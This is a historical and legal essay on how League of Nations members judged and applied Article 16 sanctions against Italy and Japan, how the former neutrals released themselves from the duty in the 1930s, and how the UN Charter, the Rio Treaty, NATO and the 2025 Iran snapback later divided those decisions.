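
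The committee passed its resolution on 6 July, according to *Political*, an inventory of League files. The Horowhenua Chronicle reported that Portugal and Switzerland suggested lifting the sanctions on 10 July, but the committee accepted a British proposal to lift them on 15 July. Each government then had to withdraw its own measures. The trade bans had lasted 240 days.

Nobody found that Italy had ended its breach. In October the Council's president had told members that they could not neglect their duties under Article 16, but nine months later they stopped performing them while Italy held all of Ethiopia. The best legal defence is that sanctions were pressure to restore peace, as several delegates had said in the Assembly, and could no longer do so once Ethiopia had lost the war. This argument is reasonable if the aim was to stop the fighting, but much weaker if it was to prevent a member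 from profiting by a breach, since the embargo was still costing Italy money.

The sanctions had done some damage. Vasconcellos said that participating countries had halved their imports from Italy and that Italy had lost an estimated half of its gold reserve. He thought the sanctions had failed because the League did not include every country.

### What individual judgment cost and what it made possible

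The dates make it hard to blame individual judgment for most of the delay in the embargo on Italy, though critics can also point to four members that did nothing and a fifth that chose which measures to apply. By 11 October, eight days after the invasion, all but a handful of members had accepted that Italy was in breach. The trade bans began 38 days later. Governments spent the interval designing the measures, finding legal powers and agreeing on a common date. They would have needed time for this even if the Council could have ordered an embargo, because customs officers would still have needed instructions with legal force.

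Their delay may nevertheless have been unlawful. According to *Procedure for Applying Sanctions*, the obligations of Article 16 take effect as soon as a violation has been determined. On this view, a government that accepted the finding on 10 October owed a complete embargo that day, and waiting until 18 November was itself a departure from the Covenant. The 1921 resolutions were no defence if Rutgers was right that they could not release members from an existing duty.

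Letting each government judge for itself whether Italy was in breach did not prevent an oil embargo either. The governments that discussed oil in November had already agreed that Italy was in breach and that they had a duty to act. They used the freedom to choose their measures that they had given themselves in 1921, and even a binding finding by the Council would have left them that freedom.

The rule made it easier for Austria, Hungary and Albania to stay out. Austria shared a land border with Italy, so its absence mattered more than the size of its economy suggests. But its delegate cited gratitude and economic weakness, not doubts about the facts, so a Council ruling on the facts would not have removed Austria's reasons for refusing. Such a ruling might have made refusal more embarrassing, or persuaded Austria to leave the League.

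Individual judgment was a good way around the Covenant's voting rules. The Assembly could not have made a unanimous finding, because Italy, Austria, Hungary and Albania all opposed it, and the Council could not have made one if Italy's vote counted. By asking each government separately, the two presidents avoided both vetoes and made possible the only broad sanctions the League ever applied. However, the Council would have reached the same finding under the unratified 1921 amendment, because the votes of Italy and Ethiopia would not have counted and all thirteen other members agreed.

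A Council ruling that bound everyone might have driven some participants away. Switzerland accepted the finding but reserved the right to judge its own limits, and Argentina did not even want to sit on a committee with "initiative" in its name. Such governments probably found it easier to join a conference than to obey an order, though no delegate said that a binding ruling would have made him withdraw.

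The same rule applied in both cases, so it cannot explain why governments acted against Italy in 1935 but had not acted against Japan. In 1935 the Committee of Six had clearer facts to work with, and Britain and France were ready to take part. Hugh Wilson, the American minister in Switzerland, gave another reason on 13 November in *The Minister in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State* (1935). He wrote that European states had no real fear of Italy but were "profoundly afraid of Germany", and that this fear was shaping what they did about sanctions.

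## Members release themselves from the duty, 1936–1939

On 1 July 1936, three days before the Assembly voted to reconsider the sanctions on Italy, seven smaller European members warned that they might not apply future sanctions. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland were often called the former neutrals because all but Finland, then part of the Russian Empire, had stayed neutral in the First World War. Hogan (1955), in *International Conflict and Collective Security*, quotes the main passages of their joint declaration. The foreign ministers wrote that repeated resorts to force had raised "some doubt" whether the conditions in which they had accepted the Covenant still existed. They did not propose to leave the League, but said that as long as members applied the Covenant "only incompletely and inconsistently", they would bear that in mind when it came to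 Article 16.

They also objected that some articles remained a dead letter while members enforced others. They probably meant Article 8, on reducing armaments, which governments kept citing in these debates as the promise nobody had kept. Hogan thinks they meant Article 16, but then the complaint would have been a reason to apply it.

The ministers had good reason to worry after Germany broke the Locarno treaties in March 1936 by sending troops into the Rhineland. Small countries could no longer count on the League to protect them, but Article 16 could still draw them into a dispute with a powerful neighbour.

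### Judging a breach and choosing whether to act

Since 1921, members had claimed the right to judge for themselves whether a breach had occurred. The seven governments were moving towards claiming a much broader right to decide whether to respond to a breach.

In the border war described earlier, State A invades State B, and State C buys its coal from State A. If State C may decide only whether a breach occurred, it can avoid an embargo only by publicly denying that State A went to war in violation of the Covenant. Other governments can check that denial against the facts, and it is hard to sustain if State A has announced its own invasion, as Italy did. If State C may choose whether to act, it can call State A the aggressor and keep buying coal, and it need only cite its own interests as the reason.

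Resolution 4 of 1921 supports only the right of members to judge whether a breach has occurred. Its reminder that they could not neglect their duties under Article 16 would be pointless if they could ignore a breach they had recognised.

A duty still has some force if a government can escape it only by telling an obvious lie, so the two rights differ in practice. They come to the same thing only for a government willing to lie, because nobody had the authority to overrule one that dishonestly denied a breach. Most of the governments that accepted the finding against Italy then took some action, and even Austria and Albania made excuses rather than deny the invasion.

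Even the Locarno note of 1925 had only let a member's situation limit how much it did, not whether it did anything.

### Four plans for Article 16

In October 1936 the Assembly set up a committee of twenty-eight states to study the "application of the principles of the Covenant". *Der Fortgang der Bestrebungen zur Reform des Völkerbundes* (1938), an article in a German law journal, summarises the committee's early work. The writer plainly disliked the League and calls the Spanish Republic "Red Spain", but describes each rapporteur's proposals in detail.

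The members disagreed even about the agenda. Chile wanted to begin by asking states outside the League what changes they would like. The Soviet delegate, Boris Stein, opposed accommodating outsiders and wanted the committee to make members' existing obligations stronger and more precise. Joseph Paul-Boncour of France agreed that this should come first. The committee assigned topics so that each camp got something, and its chairman, the Belgian lawyer Maurice Bourquin, advised everyone not to hurry.

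Lord Cranborne of Britain wrote the most ambitious report, on whether the League could include every state. He distinguished three types of League: a coercive one, whose members must apply sanctions automatically under set conditions; a non-coercive one, which could only mediate; and an "intermediate" one, whose members would decide in each case whether to apply sanctions. Cranborne thought hardly any of the absent powers would join a coercive League, while a non-coercive one might attract them but would lose most of its value. He did not formally choose a type, though the German writer was sure he favoured the intermediate one.

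Cranborne also described a vicious circle in which sanctions worked slowly and uncertainly because some large states were outside the League, and members were less willing to bear the burden of applying them because they worked badly. Universal membership might break the circle. But he allowed for another explanation of members' reluctance, that peoples and governments would not risk war unless their own interests were directly at stake. If so, bringing in the absent powers would have added more members unwilling to take that risk.

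The report on Article 16 itself was assigned to Victor Rutgers, who had written the League's 1928 memorandum on it. He thought that practically no member wanted to abandon collective security altogether, but that the former neutrals' opposition made it pointless to strengthen the duty. He suggested a resolution interpreting the article to let members apply sanctions in stages and to different degrees. Each member would still decide who the aggressor was, though the Council might give a formal opinion, preferably by simple majority. This plan interpreted the words "immediately" and "all" very loosely, but a member that recognised a breach would still have to apply sanctions.

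Paul-Boncour thought military sanctions by the whole League had no prospect of success, so he wanted regional pacts whose parties could intervene at once against a flagrant attack. Stein accepted regional arrangements only as a supplement to every member's general obligations.

| Plan | Main advocates | What a member owes once it recognises a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the duty | Soviet Union, France | Sanctions, under firmer and more precise obligations |
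| Make force regional | France | Military help to its partners in a regional pact, besides its general duties |
| Interpret the duty more loosely | Rutgers | Sanctions, by stages and to a degree that suits its situation |
| Make sanctions optional | The former neutrals and, by 1938, Britain | At most, consultation with the other members |

The committee never chose between these plans. According to Hogan, the Swedish delegate told it on 31 January 1938 that in practice the League "no longer possesses the characteristics of a coercive League". He said that members had stopped considering themselves bound to act against an aggressor, "without any amendment of the Covenant", and asked the other delegates to accept this as a "loyal and legitimate interpretation" of changed conditions. He did not want to rule out collective action, which members could still take spontaneously.

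### The Council excuses Switzerland

Switzerland asked for its own exemption. When it joined the League in 1920, the Council had declared its position unique and released it from the duty to join military sanctions or let foreign troops through. It still had to take part in economic sanctions, and in 1935 it applied some against Italy.

In September 1936 the Swiss government wrote that it could not be held to any sanctions that would seriously endanger its neutrality. In January 1938 its delegate went further, noting that Germany and Italy, two great powers on its borders, had withdrawn from the League and that two more distant great powers were absent. These facts, he said, "make the application of Article 16 by Switzerland impossible". Six weeks later Germany annexed Austria, another of Switzerland's neighbours.

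On 14 May 1938 the Council took note that Switzerland no longer intended to participate "in any manner" in sanctions, and declared that Switzerland would not be invited to do so. Le Nord's *Chronique trimestrielle* (1938), a quarterly survey of Nordic affairs, describes this as the country's complete return to its pre-1914 policy, and reports that Germany and Italy expressed satisfaction.

The Council's promise was legally odd, because paragraph 1 of Article 16 does not depend on an invitation and the Council had no general power to release a member from it. Switzerland's best argument was probably that Article 21 protected existing international engagements for securing peace, and the European powers had recognised Swiss neutrality for over a century. But Switzerland had joined the League on terms that reconciled this neutrality with an economic embargo, so Article 21 hardly explains why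 the two had become incompatible in 1938. The promise mattered in practice because members had organised the 1935 sanctions through a conference that proposed measures, and the Council was agreeing not to ask Switzerland to take part in future sanctions.

In 1921 the Assembly had refused to exempt particular states for fear that others would demand the same. Switzerland could argue that its history of permanent neutrality was unique, but other governments without that history soon claimed the same freedom. The *Declaration between Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden* (League of Nations, 1938), signed on 27 May, committed the five states to similar rules of neutrality in any war between foreign powers. Ordinary neutrality meant treating both sides alike, whereas Article 16 required members to cut off one of them.

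### The Copenhagen declaration

On 23 and 24 July 1938 the foreign ministers of Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden met in Copenhagen. Switzerland declined to come, which Le Nord attributed mainly to the Council having already given the Swiss what they wanted.

The Copenhagen ministers said they would stay in the League, but that sanctions, under present conditions and after the practice of recent years, had no "obligatory character". In the English version that Andersen (1938) printed, they applied this to every member and not only to "a particular group of States". The Swiss had asked to be excused from a duty that still bound everyone else, whereas the ministers' position meant that other members no longer owed the duty to the ministers' own countries either.

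They wanted the League to acknowledge this freedom explicitly, and their name for it helped blur the old distinction. The French text, which a German law journal reprinted as *Amtliches Kommuniqué der Konferenz der Aussenminister* (1939), calls it a "droit de libre appréciation". That can mean a right to assess the facts freely or a right to do as one thinks best. Andersen's version has a right "to judge cases on their merits", which closely resembles the wording of resolution 4. A British translation has a "right to independent judgment", while the version the Swedish foreign minister, Rickard Sandler, later read to the Assembly has "liberty of decision". Sandler's is the most accurate, because the preceding sentences of the communiqué are about whether sanctions are compulsory and do not mention how to identify a breach.

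That September, the Council used nearly the same word in its older sense in a report on Japan's war in China. Japan had left the League in 1935, but Article 17 extended Article 16 to a non-member that refused to accept the League's procedures and went to war against a member. The report, which the New Zealand Government reproduced for its parliament, says that members normally "appreciate in each particular case" whether the conditions for sanctions are fulfilled. It adds that the Assembly had already found Japan's operations illicit and that this finding kept its full force. Little doubt remained about the breach, but the members imposed no collective embargo on Japan.

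### What Britain proposed

Five days after the Copenhagen meeting, the British government told the Dominions that it was considering a similar approach. According to its confidential cable to Australia, *Lord Stanley, U.K. Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs, to Commonwealth Government* (1938), membership of the League would for the present involve "no automatic obligation to apply either economic or military sanctions". Members would have to consult one another about whether and how far to apply Article 16. Each would judge how much its own situation allowed it to do, and could take into account what the others were prepared to do.

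The plan was to apply only where "a breach of the Covenant had been established in accordance with the usual procedure". Britain was thus asking for discretion that resolution 4 had not given, to be used after a breach had been established.

The British government presented this as a temporary arrangement. In the cable, it blamed the League's reduced membership and the divisions among the remaining members, found "nothing essentially wrong with the Covenant", and looked forward to a time when members could apply it in full. It also argued that admitting the League's limits would increase the League's authority. This argument has some merit, since a small country that relied on a promise nobody meant to keep could make a fatal mistake. But warning small countries not to expect help did not require asking the Assembly to approve the refusal, as the British originally planned to do.

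### The Assembly of September 1938

The Assembly opened on 12 September 1938, when Germany's demands on Czechoslovakia had brought Europe close to war. New Zealand's delegate, W. J. Jordan, described the debate in his government's report on the Assembly. New Zealand had wanted to postpone the discussion because it thought this a bad time to argue about the wording of the Covenant.

Sandler spoke first and warned that ignoring the gap between theory and practice would do the League a great disservice. The Dutch foreign minister, Patijn, said that the Covenant was "amending itself" and claimed the right to decide in each case whether foreign troops could cross Dutch territory. Lord De La Warr, speaking for Britain, used the formula from the July cable almost unchanged. Most later speakers agreed that the automatic duty should be suspended.

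Jordan saw that the British formula, by letting each government wait to see what the others would do, gave each a reason to offer a little less than the last. He expected a "process of whittling down" until the remaining measures were too weak to matter. A fixed duty is supposed to prevent this by letting a state begin its embargo without first finding out what the others will do. De La Warr insisted that aggression would remain a matter of concern to every member. Jordan replied in his report that members were plainly concerned already but lacked the determination to act.

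The clearest opposition came from the Soviet Union and New Zealand. In a speech on 21 September, excerpted in *Litvinov to the League of Nations* (1938), Litvinov complained that speakers had dealt with what the League had failed to do. By Jordan's account, he argued that the League was still strong enough to stop aggression by acting together, but might not be for much longer. The Spanish Republic's delegate, Julio Álvarez del Vayo, blamed the crisis on governments that praised peace and neglected their duty. New Zealand would not support any "resolution, interpretation, or declaration" that weakened the Covenant. Its representative said he was speaking only so that nobody could misinterpret his silence; in 1935 the Assembly's president had counted silence as consent.

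After thirty-seven governments made formal statements on Article 16, the Latvian foreign minister, Vilhelms Munters, had to draft a report that all of them could accept. His first draft noted "the situation of fact" that the statements had created. The opponents rejected even that, because someone might later read it as admitting that the Covenant had changed, and Article 26 already set out the proper procedure for amendments. In the final text, as the New Zealand Government recorded, the Assembly expressed no opinion on the statements or on the new situation that "certain delegations" believed they had created.

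The supporters of optional sanctions could hardly have gained more through a vote. At the same session, Britain proposed letting the Council give opinions and make recommendations under Article 11 without the consent of the parties to a dispute. Twenty-nine states voted for the proposal and eleven abstained, but Poland and Hungary voted against it, which was enough to defeat it. New Zealand or the Soviet Union could presumably have blocked a resolution releasing members from Article 16 in the same way.

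### Whether a declaration could end the duty

The Copenhagen governments had three possible legal arguments.

Members claiming release from the duty could argue that years of practice had changed what Article 16 meant. Treaty parties can reinterpret their obligations through conduct, but only if that conduct reflects a common understanding, and in 1938 several members openly rejected the new reading. The practice was also mixed. Members had done little about Japan, but in 1935 all the Copenhagen seven had accepted at least the arms and financial measures against Italy, on the understanding that the Covenant required them to act.

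The 1936 declaration relied more on changed circumstances. The League had changed since 1920, and by the Copenhagen meeting Japan and Germany had left and Italy had given notice. But a government that thought the agreement had broken down could leave on two years' notice under Article 1. The seven wanted to remain members without the most burdensome obligation, and changed circumstances are a weaker argument for that than for leaving.

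They could also argue that other members had broken the Covenant first, above all by failing to disarm. That might have justified withholding help from the governments responsible, but it is hard to see why it should have released Sweden from its duty to a small member that had kept its promises.

The duty most likely survived in law. De Brouckère and Rutgers had concluded in the 1920s that even a resolution of the whole Assembly could not release members from Article 16, and statements by individual governments can hardly have had more effect. De La Warr denied any intention of modifying the Covenant's "juridical basis", and almost all the delegates agreed that its legal effect was unchanged. But the statements achieved their political purpose, because after September 1938 no member could reasonably expect the others to impose an embargo on its behalf.

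### The exclusion of the Soviet Union

Sixteen months later, the Soviet Union attacked Finland, one of the Copenhagen seven. In November 1939 it had demanded Finnish territory, some of it near Leningrad, and Finland had proposed to settle the matter under their non-aggression treaty, which had six years left. The Soviet government denounced the treaty and invaded on 30 November. Finland appealed to the League under Article 15.

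The Assembly met on 11 December, and the Soviet Union refused to attend. On 14 December, according to the Office of the Historian, the Assembly found that the Soviet Union had committed aggression and failed to observe Article 12. A war in breach of Article 12 triggers the embargo in paragraph 1 of Article 16. In 1935 the Assembly's president had avoided putting such a finding to a vote. The Assembly now made one, but it did not treat the embargo as compulsory. Members had no duty to impose it under the doctrine that Finland had helped to announce in Copenhagen.

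Instead, the Assembly asked the Council to decide what to do. The Council acted the same day under paragraph 4, which allows expulsion of a member that has violated any covenant of the League. It found that the Soviet Union had "placed itself outside the League" and was no longer a member. The vote is recorded as unanimous, with China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstaining and Iran and Peru absent.

Paragraph 4 of Article 16 requires the agreement of all the other members represented on the Council, whereas Article 5 requires only that of the members represented at the meeting. On a strict reading, the expulsion was invalid because five governments with Council seats had not agreed to it. The Council evidently did not treat abstention or absence as an obstacle.

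Paragraph 4 was much easier to use than paragraph 1. It named the body that would decide and excluded the accused state's vote, so the Soviet Union could not have vetoed its own expulsion even if it had attended. The paragraph was also openly discretionary, so a government could vote for expulsion without conceding that Article 16 bound it to do anything else. Expulsion required only the Council's vote, whereas an embargo would have needed dozens of governments to issue orders, give up trade and risk reprisals, with Finland's Nordic neighbours among the most exposed.

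The members had little to lose by expelling the Soviet Union, and this probably mattered more than the voting rule. The Council could also have used paragraph 4 to expel Italy in 1935, but it did not because Britain and France wanted Italy to stay in the League. By December 1939 the members had much less reason to keep the Soviet Union, which had signed a pact with Germany in August and joined it in dividing Poland.

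## Who decides on sanctions in treaties since 1945

By 1939 most League members claimed the right to decide both whether a state had broken the Covenant and whether to respond. Treaty-makers have since divided those decisions between individual governments and common bodies in four main ways. The United Nations Charter of 1945 gives both to the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, and the Rio Treaty of 1947 gives both to two-thirds of its American members. NATO's founding treaty of 1949 lets each ally choose its own response to an attack. Under Resolution 2231 of 2015, which the Security Council adopted to support a nuclear agreement with Iran, a single government could bring back old sanctions unless the Council voted to stop it.

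| Question | UN Charter | Rio Treaty | NATO, Article 5 | Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the breach? | The Security Council, subject to the veto | Two-thirds of the parties | Nobody named | Nobody; one state's complaint is enough |
| What must the others do? | Carry out the Council's decision | Apply the agreed measures, except force | Assist the victim | Apply the earlier UN sanctions again |
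| When? | When the Council decides | When the parties agree; each may help at once | "Forthwith" | After 30 days, unless a vote prevents it |
| With what measures? | Those the Council chooses | One or more from a fixed list | Those each ally thinks necessary | Those in six earlier resolutions |
| Who may be excused? | Anyone the Council leaves out | Nobody, except from using force | Each ally limits its own share | Nobody |

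### The Security Council decides for everyone

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of it or an act of aggression, whereas Article 16 of the League Covenant did not name anyone to find a breach. Under Article 41, the Council "may decide what measures not involving the use of armed force" members are to apply, up to a complete break in trade and diplomatic relations. Members must comply because they "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council" under Article 25.

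This is close to what Beneš had wanted in 1921. In the border war described earlier, State C may still believe that State A acted in self-defence, but once the Council has decided on an embargo, that belief no longer affects C's obligations. States C and D therefore cannot embargo opposite sides and both comply with the law.

The Charter also sets a different condition for sanctions from the one in Article 16. *Sanctions*, an encyclopedia entry by Pellet and Miron (2013), points out that the Charter provides for sanctions against a state that threatens or breaches the peace, even if that state has not broken a particular promise. League members could avoid the embargo over Manchuria by not finding that Japan had resorted to war. The Security Council does not need to make such a finding, and it has found threats to the peace in civil wars, terrorism and nuclear programmes. It does not have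 to act when it finds a threat, so Charter sanctions are binding but not automatic.

Some delegations wanted a stricter rule at the San Francisco conference, where fifty states completed the Charter between April and June 1945. Bolivia and the Philippines proposed listing the acts that would count as aggression, but the committee on enforcement rejected the idea. Its rapporteur, Joseph Paul-Boncour, who in the 1930s had wanted to make League members' obligations firmer, now reported the majority's view that any list would be incomplete and that automatic action might bring in sanctions too early. Rutgers had made almost the same objection in 1928.

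The smaller states were angrier about the veto. A decision on sanctions originally needed seven votes out of eleven and now needs nine out of fifteen, but a vote against it by China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States defeats it under either rule. On 7 June the four governments that had called the conference defended the veto. They argued that every member of the League Council, permanent or not, had always had one because the Covenant required unanimity, while under the new rule no elected member could block a decision alone.

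A deadlock in the League Council did not release any member from the embargo required by Article 16. Under the UN Charter, by contrast, if a permanent member of the Security Council vetoes sanctions, no other member has any duty to impose them. Comparing only the two councils' voting rules misses this difference.

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself, because Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement. Under such a rule, Italy, which had a permanent seat on the League Council, could have vetoed the sanctions imposed on it in 1935.

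When Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the governments that wanted sanctions had to impose them on their own authority. Pellet and Miron had already argued that such measures, taken by states that are not themselves the victims, had "flourished on the margins of the law" because the Council was so unpredictable. The Charter thus leaves the decision to individual governments only when the Council does not agree.

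### Iraq in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the Security Council determined in Resolution 660 that the invasion was a breach of the peace and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Four days later it adopted Resolution 661 by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The resolution required all states to stop imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, and nearly all exports and transfers of money to them, with exceptions for medicine and, in humanitarian cases, food. The League's trade bans on Italy had come more slowly and covered much less.

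Governments still need power under their own laws to stop shipments, but a binding decision lets a parliament grant that power in advance. Australia's *Charter of the United Nations Act 1945*, for example, allows the Governor-General to make regulations to carry out any measure short of armed force that the Council has decided on and that Article 25 requires Australia to apply. Many League members lacked such powers.

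The Council also dealt with stopping ships at sea, a problem the League had left unsolved. In Resolution 665 of 25 August 1990, it called on states with warships in the area to halt and inspect ships sailing to or from Iraq. Switzerland, which had obtained its release from all League sanctions in 1938, was not yet a UN member but applied the trade ban to Iraq.

The Charter gives exposed countries less than they had wanted from the League. Under Article 48, the Council may require action from only some members. Under Article 50, a state with "special economic problems" caused by sanctions has a right to consult the Council, but not to an exemption or compensation. Twenty-one states applied for help under Article 50 over the sanctions on Iraq. Jordan, which depended on Iraqi oil, kept importing it, and the Council's sanctions committee took note of the imports without formally approving them.

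The sanctions on Iraq were much harder to end than to start. The League had no rule for lifting an embargo. In the UN, lifting open-ended sanctions takes a new Security Council decision, which any permanent member can veto. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Council tied the sanctions to Iraqi disarmament, and most of them lasted until May 2003. By then Iraqis had lived through hyperinflation and widespread malnutrition, caused by both the sanctions and their own government.

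Resolution 661 worked as the Charter's drafters had hoped, but only with unusual luck. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier and might well have vetoed such a resolution a few years earlier. Before 1990 the Council had imposed binding sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

### Two-thirds of the American republics

The Rio Treaty, formally the *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*, gives no state a veto. The text kept by the Organization of American States treats an armed attack on one American state as an attack on all. Until the parties' foreign ministers meet, each state "may determine the immediate measures which it may individually take" to help the victim. The ministers then decide on common measures by a two-thirds vote of the states that have ratified the treaty. In a dispute between American states, the countries directly interested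 have no vote.

Article 8 of the Rio Treaty lists measures ranging from recalling ambassadors to a partial or complete break in trade and the use of armed force. Under Article 20, decisions to apply them bind every party, except that "no State shall be required to use armed force without its consent". Article 16 of the Covenant had made the same distinction between armed force and other measures, but the Rio Treaty adds a named decision-maker and a workable voting rule.

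The Rio Treaty's negotiators may also have learned from the Geneva Protocol. In a conflict between American states, the ministers must first call on both sides to stop fighting, and a refusal "will be considered in the determination of the aggressor". The refusal is only evidence, whereas under the Protocol a state that refused an armistice would have been deemed the aggressor.

The ministers used these powers against Cuba in July 1964, after Venezuela accused it of arming guerrillas. They voted 15 to 4 to order all parties to break diplomatic relations and suspend trade, except in food and medicine. Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay voted against. All four could have stayed out if each state had been free to judge for itself, but three of them broke off relations within two months. This is fairly good evidence that a binding vote can change what a reluctant government does, though American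 pressure must have helped.

Mexico refused to comply, arguing that the treaty did not authorise these measures in a case of this kind. It did not claim a general right to ignore the ministers' decisions. Nobody had the authority to overrule Mexico, and it kept its embassy in Havana.

The two-thirds rule then made the sanctions difficult to remove. In November 1974, twelve states voted to lift them and only three voted against, but the proposal needed fourteen votes, so the abstentions defeated it. The following July, the parties resolved the problem by agreeing that each could decide for itself how to deal with Cuba.

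The treaty therefore specifies who decides, which the Covenant did not, and no single state friendly to an attacker can block the vote. But a government may have to carry out a policy it opposes, and a minority can keep the policy in place after most members have stopped supporting it. It is also unclear how far the parties can act on their own, because Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers economic sanctions.

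### Each NATO ally decides what is necessary

Twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. It deals with military help rather than sanctions, but its drafters also had to decide how far to bind governments in advance. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on them all. Each ally must then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

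Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an ally that acknowledges an attack has taken place must do something, but it judges for itself how much is necessary. It could send the victim a field hospital and keep buying the attacker's coal. American senators had insisted on leaving that choice to each ally because only Congress can declare war, a difficulty Lansing had raised with Wilson in 1918. Article 5 gives a government more room than the Geneva Protocol or the Locarno note, which tied a state's contribution to its geography and armaments, which other governments could at least check.

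The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They agreed the next day that it would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed this on 2 October after the United States had shown them its evidence. Two days later they approved eight measures that the United States had asked for, including shared intelligence, access to airspace and the loan of surveillance aircraft. None of the eight obliged an ally to fight in Afghanistan.

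Governments take Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty more seriously than they ever took Article 16, although its wording is much weaker. This is probably because the allies have prepared to act on it. They have a joint command and shared war plans, and American troops have been stationed in Europe throughout the alliance's existence, so an attack would probably involve several allies before any cabinet met. The League's experts, by contrast, would not collect new figures for planning an embargo.

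Because Article 5 commits governments to so little, they have no need to reinterpret it in a crisis, as they did with "immediately" and "all" in the Covenant. But such loose wording would be a serious weakness in a treaty whose parties had made no joint preparations. They could rely only on the text, which would permit almost any response.

### Reversing the vote on Iran

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted resolutions requiring Iran to stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and imposed sanctions when it did not. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from the sanctions. The other participants in the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

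Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231 got around this with a reverse vote, usually called the "snapback". UN News (2025) sets out the procedure in paragraph 11 of the resolution, which works as follows:

1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" by another participant.
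2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the draft passes, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. If it does not pass, for whatever reason, the earlier sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

Russia can ordinarily block sanctions by voting no, but here a no vote would help to bring them back. To keep sanctions from returning, Iran's supporters need nine votes in favour and no veto. Its accusers need only one permanent member to vote no, or any seven members not to vote yes. The Geneva Protocol's presumptions would have worked in a similar way.

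The reverse vote also gives one government's judgment more force than it had under the 1921 resolutions, under which a government that found a breach committed only itself to an embargo. Under Resolution 2231, one government's belief that Iran had broken the agreement could commit every UN member to sanctions, without a court or an inspector having to agree.

The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the snapback procedure. It had left the nuclear agreement in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Security Council under the procedure, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, replied that a state that had left the agreement could not use the procedure. The Council did not hold a vote, and the UN Secretariat did not re-establish the bodies that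 had administered the sanctions. The United States declared the sanctions back in force, but almost every other government ignored them.

### The notification and votes of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They had a better claim than the Americans because they had never left the agreement. They had to act before 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. France told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, had exceeded all the agreed limits on its nuclear programme, and had restricted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

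The Security Council held the required vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even if no member had a veto.

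Russia and China then tried to delay the return of sanctions. Their draft, described in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), would have extended both the agreement and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. It failed on 26 September by the same count, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions. The 30 days ran out at 8 p.m. in New York the next day, when, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025), the sanctions were due to return.

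Iran, Russia and China did not accept that the sanctions had been revived. At the Security Council meeting on 26 September, the Russian delegate insisted that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Iran's foreign minister, Seyed Abbas Araghchi, called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". Britain replied that the UN Charter obliged every member to comply.

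One of the objectors' two main legal arguments was that the E3 had skipped a step. According to the Indian newspaper Telangana Today, the nuclear agreement has its own dispute procedure, which allows 35 days to settle a complaint, and in the objectors' view a state may go to the Council only if that procedure fails. The E3 had opened the procedure in January 2020, but Russia and China maintained that the E3 had never completed it. Britain answered that a participant's notification is "all that is required".

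Britain's position is stronger on the wording of paragraph 11, which does not make the dispute procedure a condition. The objection still has some merit, because under the nuclear agreement a complaining state is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. But a state can describe those efforts without proving that the procedure was completed.

The other argument was that the accusers had broken the agreement themselves. Russia called the E3 "chronic violators", and China traced the whole crisis to the American withdrawal and the sanctions that followed. Under a respectable legal principle, a party should not profit from its own breach. That principle would have counted heavily against the United States, which did not send the 2025 notification. It is weaker against the E3, because their alleged failure was mainly not making up for the trade Iran lost through American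 sanctions.

### Sanctions that two permanent members deny

According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions on Iran have applied again since 27 September 2025. The Secretariat restored the list of sanctioned people and companies and the website of the 1737 Committee, the Security Council committee that supervises the sanctions. The measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring sanctions on Iran* (2026).

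Russia and China have treated the subject as closed. In June 2026, when the Council met to discuss the committee, Russia asked for a vote on whether to hold the meeting. It lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and could not veto the result because the question was procedural. The United States complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular 90-day report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat temporarily do the reporting instead.

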